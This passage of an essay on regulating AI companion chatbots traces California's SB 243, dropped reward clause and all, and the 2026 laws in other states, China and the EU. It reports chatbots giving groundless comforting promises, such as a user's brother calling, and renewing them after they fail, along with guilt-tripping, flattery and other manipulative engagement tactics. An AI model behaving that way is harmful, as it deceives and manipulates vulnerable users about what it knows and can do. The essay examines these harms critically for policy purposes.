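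These commitments cover the first rule fairly well, and much of the third and fourth. But a test for emotional reliance can miss manufactured hope. A model could encourage the woman to see her friends, pass the test, and still tell her that her brother will call on Sunday. Neither document has a specific rule for what a model should do once its own comforting prediction has failed, or for when the company may ask a distressed user to pay. Both companies also wrote their own standards and can revise them.

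AI companion companies have made their most visible changes for children. In November 2025, Character.AI barred people under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. That was a much stronger measure than a rule about promises, but it did not change the characters for adults.

### How California lost its reward clause

California came close to regulating variable rewards for everyone. Senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 243 in January 2025, and CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) reproduces its versions. The first version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding minors "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". These phrases closely match the variable interval and variable ratio schedules in reinforcement research. The clause also covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates".

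By the end of March the clause protected users of all ages. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 243* (2025), described it as an attempt to respond to the addictive nature of these interactions. The state's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported it, arguing that unpredictable rewards and pressure to engage could lead to compulsive use. The Senate passed the bill in June by 28 to 5.

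The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025) gave the clause its widest interpretation in July, counting emotional cues at unpredictable times, such as an unsolicited "I miss you", as rewards. That goes beyond the psychologists' meaning, since an unsolicited message doesn't reward any particular action.

Trade groups were more worried about which products the bill covered. They argued that a phrase such as "meet a user's social needs" could cover general-purpose assistants, perhaps even one that someone used for a mock interview. The committee replied that people do form intense attachments to such systems. It cited a New York Times account of a woman who had asked ChatGPT to play an inattentive partner and came to love it. Her case supports the committee on coverage, but it also shows that some adults ask for a partner who treats them badly.

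Amendments on 4 September 2025 removed the bill's limits on unpredictable rewards and on encouraging engagement, along with its requirement for independent audits. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. The enacted law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires a suicide-prevention procedure, a notice that the chatbot is artificial where users might otherwise be misled, and a reminder to known minors at least every three hours to take a break. It does not restrict rewards or promises. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

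The official record doesn't explain why the clause was removed. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) says only that the amendments "significantly narrow the requirements". In TechCrunch's *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots*, Senator Josh Becker, a co-author of the bill, said he thought the new version addressed the harms without requiring anything technically infeasible or "just a lot of paperwork for nothing". The remark about paperwork fits the dropped reports and audits better than the reward clause. Becker may have considered the reward clause infeasible, but he doesn't mention it in the quotation.

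The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support for the bill after the September amendments. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly vote, reproduces the four complaints in the group's letter: weaker notices and protections for children, exemptions for products such as smart speakers, the loss of audits, and the delay in reporting. The reward clause isn't among them, although the group said it had further concerns.

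### Why "reward" is hard to define

Some rewards in companion apps are easy to identify. TechCrunch lists special messages, memories, storylines and the chance to unlock rare responses or new personalities. The company has to build these features and decide when they appear, so a regulator could ask it for the rules it uses.

Ordinary conversation is much harder to regulate in this way because a model's replies vary partly at random. If every pleasant reply counts as a reward, nearly every chatbot gives rewards unpredictably, including one that helps with tax returns. But if the rule covers only features that developers build, a model could alternate between affection and coldness without breaking it.

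California's original wording also left out some predictable rewards. Chen and Hiniker describe an app called Nika AI, whose companions write a journal entry about a conversation once it passes fifty exchanges. This gives people a reason to keep talking, but a ban on unpredictable rewards wouldn't apply because the number is fixed. The other half of California's clause, a ban on "encouraging increased engagement", might have covered the feature, but it could also cover a good follow-up question.

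The reward clause probably would not have protected Small, because the promised meeting never happened. A rule about promises would fit her case better and be easier to enforce, because it depends on whether the system had grounds for what it said. An investigator could establish that ChatGPT had no information about a woman on her way to a bookstore, and would not have to measure how rewarding Small found the conversation.

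The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the reward clause on free speech grounds. Under the First Amendment, American courts usually strike down a restriction based on the content of speech unless it is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling purpose. The foundation argued that the clause would have to meet this test, and that addiction to chatbots wasn't clearly serious enough to justify stopping all users, "especially adults", from using them this way.

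The evidence supports part of that argument, since researchers haven't established that chatbot addiction is a distinct disorder. The argument is weaker against a narrow rule on false claims about what a product can do. Consumer protection law already restricts such claims for many other goods, and it may apply here without a new statute. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

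### The laws of 2026

Other states soon adopted versions of what California had dropped, though only for minors. Washington's governor signed House Bill 2225 on 24 March 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), and Oregon enacted Senate Bill 1546 a week later. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the two as a new generation of rules that extend to engagement and design. New York followed in October. China's national rules had already taken effect in July, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

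| Place | Most relevant restrictions | Who is covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | None on rewards, manipulation or dependence | – | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Manipulative engagement techniques, including guilt when a user tries to leave | Minors | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Rewards meant to maximise use, guilt when a user tries to leave, false claims about capabilities | Minors | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
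| New York, S9051B | Twelve kinds of feature, including flattery and emotional appeals | Minors | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| China, Interim Measures | Induced emotional dependency and emotional manipulation | All users, with extra rules for minors | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| EU, AI Act | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | Everyone | Ban in force since February 2025 |

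Oregon's law is the closest to the clause California dropped. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from giving minors rewards or affirmations "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" they spend with it. The requirement covers rewards given "on a variable schedule or otherwise", so nobody has to prove that they were unpredictable.

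The word "purpose" then becomes the difficulty, because a relief cycle can arise without anyone at the company intending to prolong use. Oregon's ban on false claims about a companion's capabilities is more useful here because it doesn't require a purpose. The ban would probably apply if a companion told a 16-year-old that it had reported her case to the company when it had no way to do so. A prediction that her brother will call is harder to classify, because it is a claim about him, not the system.

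Many assistants may also fall outside Oregon's law. Its definition of a companion requires, among other things, that the system ask unprompted questions about emotional topics. A chatbot that asks about such topics only after the user raises them wouldn't qualify, however long the relationship lasts.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), as amended in the House, lists eight manipulative techniques. They include excessive praise designed to prolong use, statements that discourage breaks, and requests for spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". The last covers much of the rule against paywalls during quarrels, but the list does not mention failed promises.

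Washington's rule prohibits prompting a minor to return for emotional support or companionship. This prohibition may go too far. A Replika companion encouraged one of Chen and Hiniker's participants to go out and meet people, adding that she could always come back to talk. Saying this to a lonely 15-year-old would arguably break the rule, although the message encourages her to make friends and promises only what the app can provide.

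New York's law bans more than either state's. It covers chatbots that suggest they have emotions or a real relationship with a child, and the state's attorney general can seek damages, the shutdown of a chatbot or the destruction of data. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) reports that the bill also prohibits using a minor's personal information to foster engagement. Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026) describes the sponsor's concern about chatbots that simulate sadness when young users set them aside, so that the users feel guilty and keep talking.

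New York's law is broad, and Gluck told Levy that several of its categories are vague or undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company afraid of violating the ban on flattery might train its chatbot to give no praise, even to a teenager who may deserve it for finally finishing an essay. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues for transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms instead of bans and content restrictions. A rule that targeted only groundless promises that a chatbot keeps renewing would be narrower than most of New York's list and wouldn't require chatbots to be less kind.

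Connecticut's law, which takes effect in 2027, deals better with harm that nobody planned. Tobey and colleagues explain that it forbids a company from offering a companion to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions. A provider therefore can't defend itself merely by showing that it didn't intend them. But almost any language model can produce almost any kind of sentence, so the law could end up keeping minors from using companions at all. Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2025 for a similar reason. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), he warned that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on these products for minors.

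California has since moved some way back towards the first version of SB 243. Levy reports that in September 2026 Newsom signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the package also limits chatbot sessions. An auditor checking risks to children could also count failed promises, although a time limit alone wouldn't stop a chatbot from making them.

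### Adults and age checks

The American bans would do little for the people in the best-documented cases. Small, Allan Brooks and Chad Nicholls were all adults, as were the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed. China's broader rules prohibit inducing emotional dependency that could distort real-life relationships, and using emotional manipulation to push people into irrational decisions, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). A chatbot that persuaded someone to spend her savings preparing for an invented meeting might well break the second rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether the draft, which appeared in December 2025, would apply only to companions or to virtually all chatbots.

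The EU's ban also protects adults, and it covers a technique's effects as well as its aims. But it applies only if the technique leads someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A disappointing evening on a beach might not be harmful enough. Nicholls spent six months and a large sum of money on a product that never worked, which would make a stronger case if investigators could show that ChatGPT's assurances kept him working on it.

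Extending the American bans to adults would revive the objection about autonomy. *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, suggests that such bills seek "to determine the contours of a healthy synthetic relationship". Adults have good reason to want to decide that for themselves, but they can't do so properly if the system misleads them about what it knows or can do. The case for protecting adults is therefore strongest for the rules on promises. It is weaker for flattery, romance and sad farewells, which many adults recognise and some enjoy.

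Laws for minors can also affect adults. Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, points out that companies must either remove the restricted features for New York users or establish that users who want them are adults. Brinsa expects everyone to get the child's version until they prove their age. An adult who declines to show identification might then lose a stormy romance she had chosen to have with a chatbot. Age checks also might not protect adults from manipulation, since a chatbot could still tell a verified user that her brother will call and give her a new date each time he doesn't.
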